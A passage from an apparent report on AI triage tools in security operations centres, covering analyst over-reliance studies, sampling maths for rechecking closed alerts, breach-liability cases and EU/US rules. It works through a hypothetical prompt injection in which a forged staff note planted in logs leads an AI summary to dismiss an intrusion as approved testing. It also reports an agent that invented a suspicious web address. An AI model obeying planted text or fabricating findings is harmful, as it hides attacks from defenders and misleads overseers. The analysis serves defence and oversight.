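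Breitinger and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's answer too readily and examine it less closely than something they worked out themselves. They did not test examiners, and the 1999 study they cite for the term, by Skitka and colleagues, used a simulated flying task, so it doesn't show how security analysts behave.

In Bono's trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Bono randomly assigned 56 of them to see the AI tool's verdict and a short explanation, while 52 worked without AI. The remaining 59 got their emails in the order the tool had chosen but did not know that AI was involved.

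The tool had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to introduce errors. Bono changed the verdict on some malicious emails to "not malicious" and used an explanation from a similar harmless email. Each analyst's queue contained one of these emails. After a successful attack on the tool, an analyst would see much the same thing, with a wrong verdict, a plausible reason and the original evidence still available.

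| What the analysts did | With the AI verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the tool wrongly called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Condemned a harmless email that the tool wrongly called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | 86% | 65% |
| Correctly identified a malicious email | 88% | 82% |

The first and third differences are statistically clear, while the other two could be due to chance. When the tool labelled an alert malicious, analysts checked it about as carefully as they would have without the tool. They checked much less carefully when it labelled an alert benign, which helps an attacker who wants to hide an intrusion.

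The analysts had reason to trust the tool, because Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues. Such trust is sensible when a tool's mistakes are accidental, but an attacker can choose which alerts fall into the other 5%. The order of the emails may also explain part of the effect, because the analysts who saw verdicts met the disguised email later in the queue. The third group could separate the two causes, but for these mistakes Bono uses only the analysts without AI as the comparison.

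Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing benign verdicts, since they mostly agree with them. The same figures could also support keeping the review, because analysts who saw the false verdict still caught 54% of the disguised emails, and a system that closes them automatically would catch none. Analysts who saw no verdict caught 83%, so a SOC could ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the tool's. Doing this for every alert would create a lot of extra work, because analysts without AI misjudged 35% of the harmless emails, while those with it misjudged 14%.

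### Analysts at work

Experiments can exaggerate or understate what people do in their own jobs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* followed six experienced analysts at a university SOC who used an AI agent on 108 real tickets (the records of alerts under investigation) between April and July 2026. The agent gathered evidence and drafted a report, and the analyst decided how to close the ticket. Analysts reused the agent's text in 91% of their reports, including 35 that they copied word for word.

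Analysts closed seven of the 30 tickets that the agent had judged malicious as benign, but they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those 38 verdicts may all have been right, since nobody independently rechecked them. Still, the pattern resembles Bono's, in that people challenged malicious verdicts and accepted benign ones. Analysts also deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty from 26 tickets, so the final reports made those findings look more certain than the agent had rated them.

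Analysts became willing to use the agent when it gave them evidence they could check at a glance. At first it reported its lookups in text, and analysts hardly used it. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages, which the text-only model could not have invented. By the last four weeks, analysts were using the agent on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets, though other improvements also helped. A screenshot proves that a result is genuine, but it can't show the result of a search the agent never made, and a screenshot of the bedding shop's log would reproduce the forged note.

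One analyst caught the agent inventing a suspicious web address by asking where it had come from. Omissions are harder to catch this way because nothing in the agent's output prompts the reader to ask about them.

Other trials show benefits from AI help but provide little evidence about manipulation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using a Dropzone AI product finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the 148 participants investigated two escalated alerts in which a person had to confirm a malicious finding. The study therefore did not measure what happens when the tool wrongly dismisses an attack.

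How a tool gives advice also makes a difference. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), one-time guidance on which details to examine raised analysts' accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5%, while iterative guidance left it unchanged. The reported statistics imply only about 13 participants, so the result is a reason to test a tool's interface but too weak to support a general design rule.

There is less evidence about time pressure. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, SOC staff rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, and a few admitted that they did not always check the model's output. They blamed heavy workloads, fatigue and habit. One manager said a review can gradually disappear as people skip it once because the tool has been working well, then skip it again. Bono paid participants partly for speed but did not compare hurried analysts with unhurried ones. Thurner and colleagues leave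 an experiment with senior and junior analysts under time pressure to future work, so the size of the effect in a SOC is unknown.

Most interviewees wanted AI tools to err towards raising alarms. Such a bias would make attacks harder to hide but easier to fake. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that faking an attack may already be easier than hiding one.

### What a reviewer cannot learn from a summary

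AI summaries leave out important facts even when nobody attacks the tool. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the study's fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were more readable and consistent.

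A reviewer who sees only the summary can't detect an omission, however skilled they are. Suppose the bedding shop has a quiet Monday, and on Tuesday someone attacks it and plants text that keeps the attack out of the summary. The two days' summaries could be identical, so a reviewer who questions 5% of quiet-day summaries would also question 5% of the doctored ones.

Checklists have the same problem. Nakajima advises reviewers to check that a response follows the required format, contains no suspicious commands and stays within the expected scope. These checks help against an agent that attempts something dangerous, but a false report of "no threat" passes all three.

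Opening the original evidence is better, provided the reviewer sees what the model received. Breitinger and colleagues call the difference between what a person sees and what a model receives a "perception gap". White text on a white background is invisible to a person, but software may extract it and pass it to the model. A person can also read words in a picture that a text-only model never receives. A SOC can narrow the gap by showing the reviewer the exact text the model received, with the attacker-written parts marked.

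Ordinary software can find some omissions without interpreting the evidence. If the SIEM raised 412 alerts and the summary accounts for 411, a program can identify the missing one. This works only if the summary must list every alert it covers, and it will not catch an alert that is listed but described too mildly.

### Rechecking closed alerts at random

A SOC that can't review every closed alert can recheck a random sample. The chance of discovering at least one of *m* manipulated alerts is

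1 − (1 − *f* × *c*)ᵐ

where *f* is the share of closed alerts that staff recheck and *c* is the chance that a reviewer recognises a manipulated one. Bono's figures offer rough values for *c*. They are 0.54 for reviewers who see the tool's verdict and 0.83 for those who don't.

If the tool closes 1,000 alerts a day and a reviewer takes three minutes to recheck one, rechecking 5% of them takes two and a half hours, and rechecking 20% takes ten.

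| Share rechecked | Reviewer sees the verdict | 1 manipulated alert | 5 manipulated alerts | 20 manipulated alerts | 100 manipulated alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 3% | 13% | 42% | 94% |
| 5% | No | 4% | 19% | 57% | 99% |
| 20% | Yes | 11% | 44% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 20% | No | 17% | 60% | 97% | Over 99% |

Random rechecking is therefore good at revealing a repeated trick but can easily miss a single careful intrusion. The real chances of detection may also be lower than calculated, because the formula treats each alert as independent, and a cover story that fools a reviewer once may do so every time. Bono's disguised emails also contained no text written to mislead the analyst about the evidence.

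Finding no errors in a sample of closed alerts is weaker evidence than it appears. If staff recheck 50 alerts a day for 30 days and find no errors in the 1,500, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2%, by the rule of three. That means up to 60 of the 30,000 alerts closed that month could still be wrong. If reviewers recognise only 83% of mistakes, the figure rises to about 72.

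Staff can choose which alerts to recheck more effectively if the tool records which fields each verdict relied on. Suppose 100 of the day's 1,000 closed alerts depended on text an outsider could have written. If staff spend 40 of their 50 rechecks on that group, the chance of examining any one of its alerts rises from 5% under random selection to 40%. They should still draw the other ten from the remaining 900, since an attacker who learns that nobody checks a certain kind of alert will use that kind.

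Attackers reuse text that they think works, as the copied FRUITSHELL comment shows. Staff who find a forged note in one closed alert can therefore search the others for the same wording, which can expose many more forgeries.

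## Who was held responsible for mishandled alerts, 2013 to 2026

Courts and regulators have already dealt with organisations that received an accurate warning of an attack and failed to act on it in time. In the cases below, people or ordinary software mishandled the warnings, and none of the cases depended on a manipulated AI summary. In most of these cases, the organisation that held the data had to answer for the failure, even if a supplier had contributed to it.

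### Target's unanswered alerts

In November 2013, attackers entered the network of the US retailer Target with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malware on the tills and took about 40 million card numbers, along with contact details for up to 70 million customers.

Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that FireEye's detection software had raised alerts at Target on 30 November and 2 December 2013. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore passed them to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which did not act on them. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had switched that function off. Target learned of the theft only when the US Department of Justice contacted it on 12 December.

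Target later said that its staff had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. Attackers plant text to cause this kind of triage error, but no planted text was involved here.

In May 2017, Target agreed to pay $18.5 million to 47 states and the District of Columbia, which had investigated it under their consumer protection laws. It also agreed to appoint an executive to run its security programme and to let an outside firm assess it. Separate settlements with customers and banks cost it more.

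Shareholders sued Target's directors and officers in a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to Target. A committee appointed by the board reviewed the claims for almost two years and recommended dropping them, and a federal judge dismissed the case in July 2016. The chief executive and the head of IT had resigned in 2014, but no court held either of them liable.

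### Capita's 58-hour delay

Capita, a British company that administers pensions and other services for clients, ran its own SOC and sold SOC services to others. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated how Capita handled one alert in March 2023. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious file |
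| 22 March, 08:00 | Detection software raises an alert with the second-highest priority |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | The SOC receives a notice of a missed response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs in to another machine with a powerful administrator account |
| 23 March, 13:06 | The software detects malware collecting saved passwords on the first computer |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC quarantines that computer |
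| 29 and 30 March | The attacker copies about 975 gigabytes of data |
| 31 March | The attacker deploys ransomware, and Capita reports the breach |

The stolen data concerned 6,656,037 people. Capita's target was to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour. The ICO concluded that a response within one hour, or even four, would probably have confined the attack to a single computer.

Capita objected that its one-hour target was an internal ambition that the ICO had no right to enforce. The ICO replied that a company's own targets are relevant to whether its security was adequate. It also found that Capita's target was typical of the 16 other SOC services it checked, whose targets for similar alerts averaged just over an hour.

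Capita also blamed an unusually high number of alerts. High-priority alerts had doubled in March compared with the previous six months. But the SOC had met its target for fewer than 30% of high-priority alerts in every month since November 2022, and it did worse in January than in March, despite having fewer of them. Often only one analyst was on shift, whereas the ICO considered three typical for a company of Capita's size.

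Capita's third argument was that software had stopped the malicious file at once. The ICO noted that Capita had not mentioned this in its earlier answers. The file had run long enough to install two more malicious programs, and a person still had to isolate the computer.

The ICO criticised the alert's priority as well as the delay. It thought a properly configured tool would have recognised the two programs and automatically raised the alert to the highest level. Capita was therefore held responsible for its software's incorrect rating, which matters for any SOC that lets an AI tool set priorities.

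In October 2025, the ICO fined Capita's parent company £8 million over its own data, for which it was responsible, and its pensions subsidiary £6 million over data it processed for pension schemes. Both fines were for inadequate security, which included slow responses to alerts and a failure to stop an intruder from moving between Capita's systems and gaining greater access. The £14 million total was therefore not a penalty for slow responses alone.

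The ICO first proposed fining Capita £45 million. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), the regulator took account of Capita's later improvements and its support for the people affected. Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal. Capita also faced a High Court claim, which had 3,973 named claimants by April 2024.

### Medibank and its outside provider

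The Australian privacy regulator's case against Medibank, a health insurer, is still undecided. The Australian Information Commissioner's *Concise Statement* (2024) sets out the regulator's allegations about a breach that affected 9.7 million people.

According to the regulator, someone working for an IT contractor had saved Medibank passwords in a web browser, which copied them to a home computer. Malware stole them from there in August 2022. The attacker could then log in to Medibank's network from outside, because the company did not require a second proof of identity.

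On 24 and 25 August, detection software sent several alerts about the intruder to a Medibank security email address. The regulator alleges that neither Medibank nor its service provider, whose name is blacked out in the public document, triaged or escalated them properly. More alerts followed while the attacker took about 520 gigabytes of data, including health claims.

Medibank's security team finally triaged a serious alert on 11 October and called in a forensics company. The team did not know that customer data had been stolen until at least 16 October, more than seven weeks after the first alerts. The attacker began publishing the data in November.

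The regulator lists steps that would have been reasonable for Medibank to take, but doesn't argue that it should have read every alert itself. The steps include a first-level review of every alert from this software, written rules for escalation, and regular checks of the reviewers' work for missed attacks and false alarms. The regulator also says that any contract outsourcing a security task should have made clear who was responsible for what. A SOC could apply all of these steps to an AI tool that does the first-level review.

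Medibank is the only defendant in the regulator's case. The regulator alleges that it failed to take reasonable steps to protect personal information, for which the maximum penalty was A$2.22 million per contravention. In its main argument, the regulator counts one contravention for each person, which gives a theoretical maximum of about A$21.5 trillion. That is some 3,000 times Medibank's annual revenue, so it does not help predict the actual penalty.

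In October 2025, the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million over a breach affecting more than 223,000 people, or about A$26 per person. Fogarty and Callaghan (2025) describe this in *A turning point* as the first civil penalty case under Australia's Privacy Act. Their firm, DLA Piper, represents the privacy regulator in its case against Medibank.

Customers and shareholders have also sued. MLex, a legal news service, lists two shareholder lawsuits in the state of Victoria. Sinha (2025), in *Medibank data-breach class action, Australia privacy regulator's case likely to run jointly*, reported that a judge expected to hear the customers' class action together with the regulator's case. Maguire (2026), in *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*, reported that the class action will go to trial that month for at least four weeks. The claims about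 mishandled alerts remain allegations until a court rules.

### Suing the security supplier

An organisation that pays for a failure may try to recover the money from its security supplier. Affinity Gaming, a Las Vegas casino operator, tried this with Trustwave, a security company it hired in 2013 to investigate a theft of customers' card data. Trustwave reported in January 2014 that the breach was contained.

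Affinity sued Trustwave in a US federal court in December 2015. It alleged that a second security company, Mandiant, had found the intrusion continuing after Trustwave declared it over. Affinity called Trustwave's investigation "woefully inadequate" and made claims including fraud, gross negligence and breach of contract. Trustwave denied wrongdoing. The case does not appear to have produced a public ruling on the quality of the investigation, so it has little value as a precedent. But it is the closest of these cases to a dispute over a false AI summary, because the customer had relied on a written conclusion that the danger had passed.

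Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike has gone further. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its security software that crashed Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million.

CrowdStrike blames the length of the disruption on Delta's old computer systems and refusal of help. It also relies on the companies' 2022 contract, which limits liability and excludes indirect losses. Its lawyer expects the contract to cap any payment "in the single-digit-millions of dollars". Even $9 million would be less than 2% of the losses Delta claims. According to Security Management, CrowdStrike filed its own lawsuit on the day Delta sued, blaming Delta's negligence for the scale of the cancellations.

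Delta's dispute with CrowdStrike depends partly on the economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from avoiding the limits in a contract by presenting a financial loss under that contract as a separate civil wrong, such as negligence. In May 2025, Georgia judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe rejected Delta's general arguments against the rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes the judge's reasoning that two large, experienced companies could have agreed otherwise.

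However, Ellerbe let Delta pursue two claims that the liability cap might not cover. One is for gross negligence, because Delta alleges that CrowdStrike hardly tested the update before sending it to every customer at once. The other is for computer trespass, because Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates. Courts often refuse to apply a liability cap to gross negligence, so Delta could recover far more than the contract allows.

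At this stage the judge only had to decide whether Delta's allegations, if true, would support a claim. CrowdStrike said the negligence claim survived because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*. Courts rarely recognise such a relationship in an ordinary business deal, so Delta may still lose on this point.

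In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) described the case as still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence before any trial. Airline passengers, who were not party to the contract, sued CrowdStrike for negligence over their delayed flights, but a court dismissed their case and an appeal court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Courts also dismissed all the derivative suits against CrowdStrike's directors and officers that spring. In June, the US government closed its investigation into Delta's part in the disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

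### SolarWinds and its security chief

Regulators rarely pursue the individuals in charge of security. In October 2023, however, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued both SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, after the 2020 break-in through the company's network-monitoring software.

The SEC accused SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, of misleading investors. SolarWinds had described strong security practices on its website, while internal messages described serious weaknesses. Two customers had also reported suspicious activity involving its software in 2020, months before SolarWinds announced the attack that December. The SEC argued that the company had missed the significance of these warnings and should have told investors about the incidents in its announcement.

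In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He found that the claims about the announcement relied on hindsight and speculation, and he rejected the argument that weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls. He allowed the fraud claims over the website statement to proceed against both the company and Brown.

The SEC dropped the surviving claims against Brown on 20 November 2025 and can't bring them again. It said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Brown faced two years of litigation but no penalty or finding of fraud. The claims had concerned public statements about security, and a security chief who misreads an alert in good faith is in a different position from one who assures investors that a known weakness doesn't exist.

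### Outsourcing, foreseeability and records

Hiring a supplier has not protected the organisation that holds the data from regulators. In Medibank's case, the regulator blames both the company and its provider for the missed alerts, but has sued only Medibank. A supplier that processes personal data itself can also be liable to a regulator, as Capita's pensions subsidiary was, though the ICO pointed out that the subsidiary's clients had security duties of their own. The Delta case suggests that whether a customer can recover its losses from a supplier depends heavily on their contract.

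An organisation is in a weaker position if it knew about the problem beforehand. Capita's senior managers had been worried about the SOC's performance, and in September 2022 staff asked for money to improve it. The company approved the plan in January 2023, two months before the attack. After the attack, Capita more than doubled its number of analysts, which the ICO took as evidence that the company could have afforded them earlier.

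The regulator makes a similar argument about Medibank. A risk assessment in June 2020 listed the lack of a second login check as a "critical" defect, and an audit in August 2021 found the check missing for privileged users on some systems. Staff also drew up security controls in 2020 that the company never put into effect. By the same reasoning, a SOC that has seen its AI tool accept a forged note in a test would find it hard to argue that a real forgery was unforeseeable.

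The SolarWinds case shows a limit to this argument. The judge did not think investors could hold the company to an understanding that came only with the later discovery, even though the two customers' reports look like obvious warnings in hindsight.

Good records can help either side. The ICO used Capita's response times to reject its excuse about alert numbers, and noticed that the company's later account of the first minutes did not match its earlier answers. A SOC that uses an AI tool would need to record the exact text the tool received and the verdict it returned.

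A company may also have to disclose its own investigation. In 2025, the Federal Court of Australia considered whether Medibank had to give the class action's lawyers several reports on the attack, including a "Root Cause Analysis" by the consultancy Deloitte. Medibank claimed legal privilege, which protects documents made mainly to get legal advice.

Medibank's privilege claim failed for three Deloitte reports because, as AustLII's *Litigation and Investigations* explains, they also served other important purposes, such as public relations and dealing with a financial regulator. Medibank had also told the stock exchange that it would carry out one report's recommendations, so it lost any privilege over those recommendations. The court did protect narrower technical reports by outside investigators. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia refused Medibank permission to appeal in *Medibank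 Private Limited v McClure* (2026).

Public reports of text planted in malware and logs don't name any defender whose AI tool was misled, so courts and regulators have little to rule on. A case about a misled AI tool would also be harder to judge than Capita's. Capita's alert was in plain English and marked high priority, so the ICO could easily say what a competent analyst should have done. If an attacker had misled an AI tool with a convincing note about an approved test, the company could argue that the note would have misled a careful analyst too. The other side would then have to show that the company should have checked the claim against a record the attacker could not write to.

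## Responsibility for a manipulated AI summary in 2026

Suppose the forged staff note in the bedding shop example works. The shop sells across the European Union and pays an outside company to run its SOC. That company uses a software vendor's triage tool, which runs on another company's language model.

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 2nd, 10:00 | The attacker's request sets off an alert, and the AI summary calls it approved testing |
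| Monday 2nd, 10:20 | An analyst at the hired SOC reads the summary and closes the alert |
| 3rd to 9th | The attacker copies the records of 40,000 customers |
| Monday 16th, 09:00 | A researcher tells the shop that its customer list is for sale |
| Tuesday 17th, 15:00 | An investigator opens the original log, finds the SQL fragment and the note, and confirms the theft |

### What each party owed

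The attacker committed the crime and owes compensation for all the damage, but victims can rarely identify an attacker, let alone collect money from one. Others may still be liable. In a December 2023 ruling on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must prove its security was adequate, although a successful attack does not in itself prove otherwise. The shop would therefore have to justify its reliance on the summary.

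**The analyst** owes the SOC company reasonable care. If the company's procedures required someone to open the log behind every web attack alert, the analyst broke them. If they allowed analysts to close alerts based on a summary, the analyst did the job as designed. Data protection fines fall on organisations, so an honest mistake would be a matter for the employer.

The security chief should know what the AI tool reads, test it with planted text and decide which alerts a person must check. A chief who learns that the tool accepts forged notes also needs to tell the board. US regulators pursued SolarWinds' security chief over public assurances about security, so an honest internal warning also helps protect the chief.

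**The board** doesn't need to read alerts. It has to make sure that somebody competent does, and that the budget allows for it.

**The SOC provider** owes the shop whatever its contract promises. The provider is probably also a "processor" under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because the logs contain personal data, which would give it its own legal duty to keep that data secure.

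**The tool vendor** controls how the attacker's text reaches the model and whether the summary shows where a claim came from. **The model developer** has no contract with the shop. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for the companies that build on them. A developer that documented the risk of planted text would have a good answer if the vendor complained.

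### Which rules apply to which company

The GDPR applies to the shop because it holds customers' personal data. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, but generally not a retailer that sells its own goods. It also covers companies that provide security services to others, so the hired SOC has NIS2 duties unless it is a small company.

If the victim were an electricity supplier, Article 20 of NIS2 would also require its management body to approve the company's cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training. Members of that body can be liable if the company fails to take adequate measures. Those measures must cover suppliers, including weaknesses specific to each one. For the most important companies, authorities can ask for a temporary ban on a chief executive as a last resort.

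NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, and how far a director is personally liable depends on the country. Governments had to pass these laws by October 2024, and many were late.

A bank would come under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 28 makes a financial company fully responsible for its obligations at all times, even when it uses an outside technology provider. Its contracts must require the provider to help during an incident. For important functions, they must also set precise performance targets and give the company the right to inspect the provider. A bank could not defend itself by showing that it had hired a reputable SOC, although the contract might help it recover money afterwards.

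A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K sets this requirement. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. It must also disclose each year how its board oversees cyber risk.

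Banking groups want the SEC to drop the disclosure rule. LexBlog describes a May 2025 petition in which five associations argued that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to the authorities. They asked again in April 2026, when the rule was still in force, in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026). According to freewritings.law, they would also accept much narrower requirements with legal protection for statements about future risks.

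The table applies each deadline to the invented timeline, assuming the victim is the kind of company the deadline covers and became aware of the theft at 15:00 on Tuesday 17 November.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | Early warning by Wednesday 18th, 15:00; fuller notice by Friday 20th, 15:00; final report a month after that notice |
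| DORA | Awareness, then classification as a major incident | Four hours after classification, and normally no later than Wednesday 18th, 15:00 |
| GDPR | Awareness of a personal data breach | Friday 20th, 15:00 |
| SEC Item 1.05 | The company's decision that the incident is material | If it decides on Friday 20th, Friday 27th, because Thanksgiving is not a business day |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours. Companies would also have to tell the regulator only about breaches likely to cause a "high risk" to people, whereas now they must report any breach unless it is unlikely to cause a risk. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) suggests that the higher threshold may matter more than the extra day. That seems right for the bedding shop, because the theft of names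 and delivery addresses might fall below the new threshold, in which case the regulator would never hear of the manipulated summary.

The proposal is not yet law. Member governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still had to negotiate with Parliament. The package would also give companies a single place to file the reports they now send separately under NIS2, the GDPR and DORA, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The NIS2 and DORA deadlines would stay the same.

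### When the shop became aware

Three of the four reporting deadlines depend on when an organisation becomes aware of the incident, and the shop's systems held evidence of the attack from the morning of 2 November. If the GDPR deadline had been counted from then, it would have passed on Thursday 5 November, while the theft was still going on undetected.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its breach notification guidelines that a company is aware of a breach when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, the company may investigate briefly before the notification period begins. The Commission's NIS2 rules for security providers and some other digital companies set a similar test, to be applied after the company has made a timely assessment of the suspicious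 event.

By this test, the shop became aware on 17 November, or perhaps on the 16th if the researcher's message included convincing proof. Having records stored in a SIEM does not amount to certainty. Almost every undiscovered intrusion leaves some trace in a log, so if stored evidence counted as awareness, most companies would miss the deadline before they had found anything to report.

The hired SOC is a processor, so it must tell its customer about a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. The Board's guidelines treat the customer as aware once the processor has told it. Here, the analyst saw an alert but believed it was a test, so the SOC knew of no breach to report. If the analyst had recognised the attack on 2 November and forgotten to call the shop, the SOC would have broken its duty, but the shop's time limit for notification would still not have started until the SOC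 told it.

A serious objection to this reading is that a company could buy a poor tool, never check its work and stay innocently unaware for months. A regulator could respond by asking when the company *should* have known, but the wording of the GDPR deadline doesn't clearly allow that. The GDPR's requirement for appropriate security provides a better answer. One of the recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) refers to measures that establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. A company that cannot discover breaches therefore has a security problem, even if it notifies on time.

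The shop would not save much by successfully arguing that it was unaware of the breach, because inadequate security carries the same maximum fine as late notification, €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% if the regulator treats the security failure as a violation of the GDPR's basic principle of data security.

The shop's position would be worse in two cases. If the tool had correctly labelled the alert malicious but nobody had read the label, the shop could not blame a false summary, though it might still deny that anyone had reasonable certainty. If the shop had let the tool close alerts without a human check, a regulator could argue that the shop had handed over the assessment it was legally expected to make. Nobody has yet tested either argument on an AI triage tool.

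The forged note can also slow the investigation. An investigator who asks the same tool about 2 November may get the same answer about approved testing and take it as confirmation. The company may investigate briefly before the clock starts, but it would have trouble defending days lost by relying on a tool that had already been wrong.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and SIEM products

The rules described so far mostly apply to organisations that use security tools. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to the makers of software and connected devices. Most of it takes effect on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report actively exploited weaknesses and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026. This reporting duty covers products already on the market as well as new ones.

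The act lists SIEM systems as "important" products of class I. From December 2027, a SIEM maker may assess its own product only if it follows recognised standards or certification in full. Otherwise an outside body must check it. Intrusion detection systems are in class II, which always requires an outside check. The classification depends on a product's core function, so a SIEM with a built-in AI assistant is still a SIEM. An assistant sold separately may not be one, so the stricter assessment could miss the part of the system that an attacker can send instructions to.

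A tool that runs entirely on the vendor's computers may also fall outside the act. The act covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, such as the cloud service behind an installed program. A service that customers use only through a browser generally falls under NIS2.

The act requires tools within its scope to reach the market without known exploitable weaknesses, as judged by a risk assessment. Read literally, that could ban any language model that reads logs, since planted text is a known weakness with no complete fix. Under a more workable reading, compliance would depend on whether the vendor had assessed the risk and limited the harm, for example by labelling text from outsiders and not letting the model close alerts. Regulators have not settled which reading applies.

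The act now requires a vendor to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The forged note in the bedding shop case exploited such a weakness, though the vendor might say that the model merely made a mistake. If vendors report such cases, Europe's cybersecurity authorities will learn of successful attacks that nobody has made public. Conventus Law notes that, under the proposed reforms, a vendor's report of a severe incident could also satisfy NIS2.

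### Why the AI Act mostly leaves these tools alone

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Their makers must manage risks, test accuracy and design for human oversight, and the organisations using them must keep logs for at least six months. One high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid. Recital 55 excludes components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from this category (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*).

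According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat an AI system that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor power loads or shutdown procedures as high-risk, but not one that monitors the same grid's networks for cyber attacks. The draft also limits the high-risk category to organisations that a government has formally designated as critical. The bedding shop would be outside the category on both counts.

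This distinction works reasonably well for a tool that only writes summaries, because a person decides whether to act on them, but less well for an agent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component, which now includes AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. A security agent that can disconnect equipment in a power station could arguably meet that definition. The vendor would reply that the agent serves only cybersecurity, but that defence relies on a recital. A recital can help interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the vendor might lose.

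The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties for critical infrastructure and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay changes little for SOC tools, because most would not have been classed as high-risk anyway.

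As an organisation that uses AI, the shop's SOC does have one general duty, which is to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The European Union softened this duty in July 2026, so organisations no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A SOC that had never told its analysts about planted text would still struggle to show that it had taken suitable measures.

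### Who can claim under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, expressly including software and AI systems, even if nobody can prove negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it did not yet apply to any product in early December. The triage tool in the example is older, and lawyers have long disputed whether the previous directive, from 1985, covers software. A major later update could count as a new product, which would bring the tool under the new rules.

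Several features would help a victim of a manipulated AI tool. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract, and that liability is not reduced because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, in technically difficult cases, can presume a defect. The manufacturer may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product, but that argument would fail for prompt injection, which researchers have studied for years.

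The limits on claims remove most of this benefit. Only natural persons can claim, so neither the shop nor its SOC can use the directive. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), harm to property that the victim does not use exclusively for work, or harm to data that the victim does not use for professional purposes. Neither loss of privacy nor purely financial loss is enough by itself. Most of the 40,000 customers in the example would have no claim, because the attacker copied their data without destroying it.

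A different attack could lead to a claim. If a photo storage company's security tool dismissed an intrusion and the attacker wiped customers' family pictures, those customers would have lost private data. They would still have to show that a defect in the tool caused the loss, which would be hard because many other things would also have had to go wrong.

### What the contracts leave with the customer

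The shop can't use the directive, so it depends on its contracts. Three large suppliers usually promise little, judging by the standard terms they published before 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to the models inside many tools, and CrowdStrike sells security products directly. Large customers can negotiate different terms.

| Supplier | What the customer accepts about errors | Usual limit on liability |
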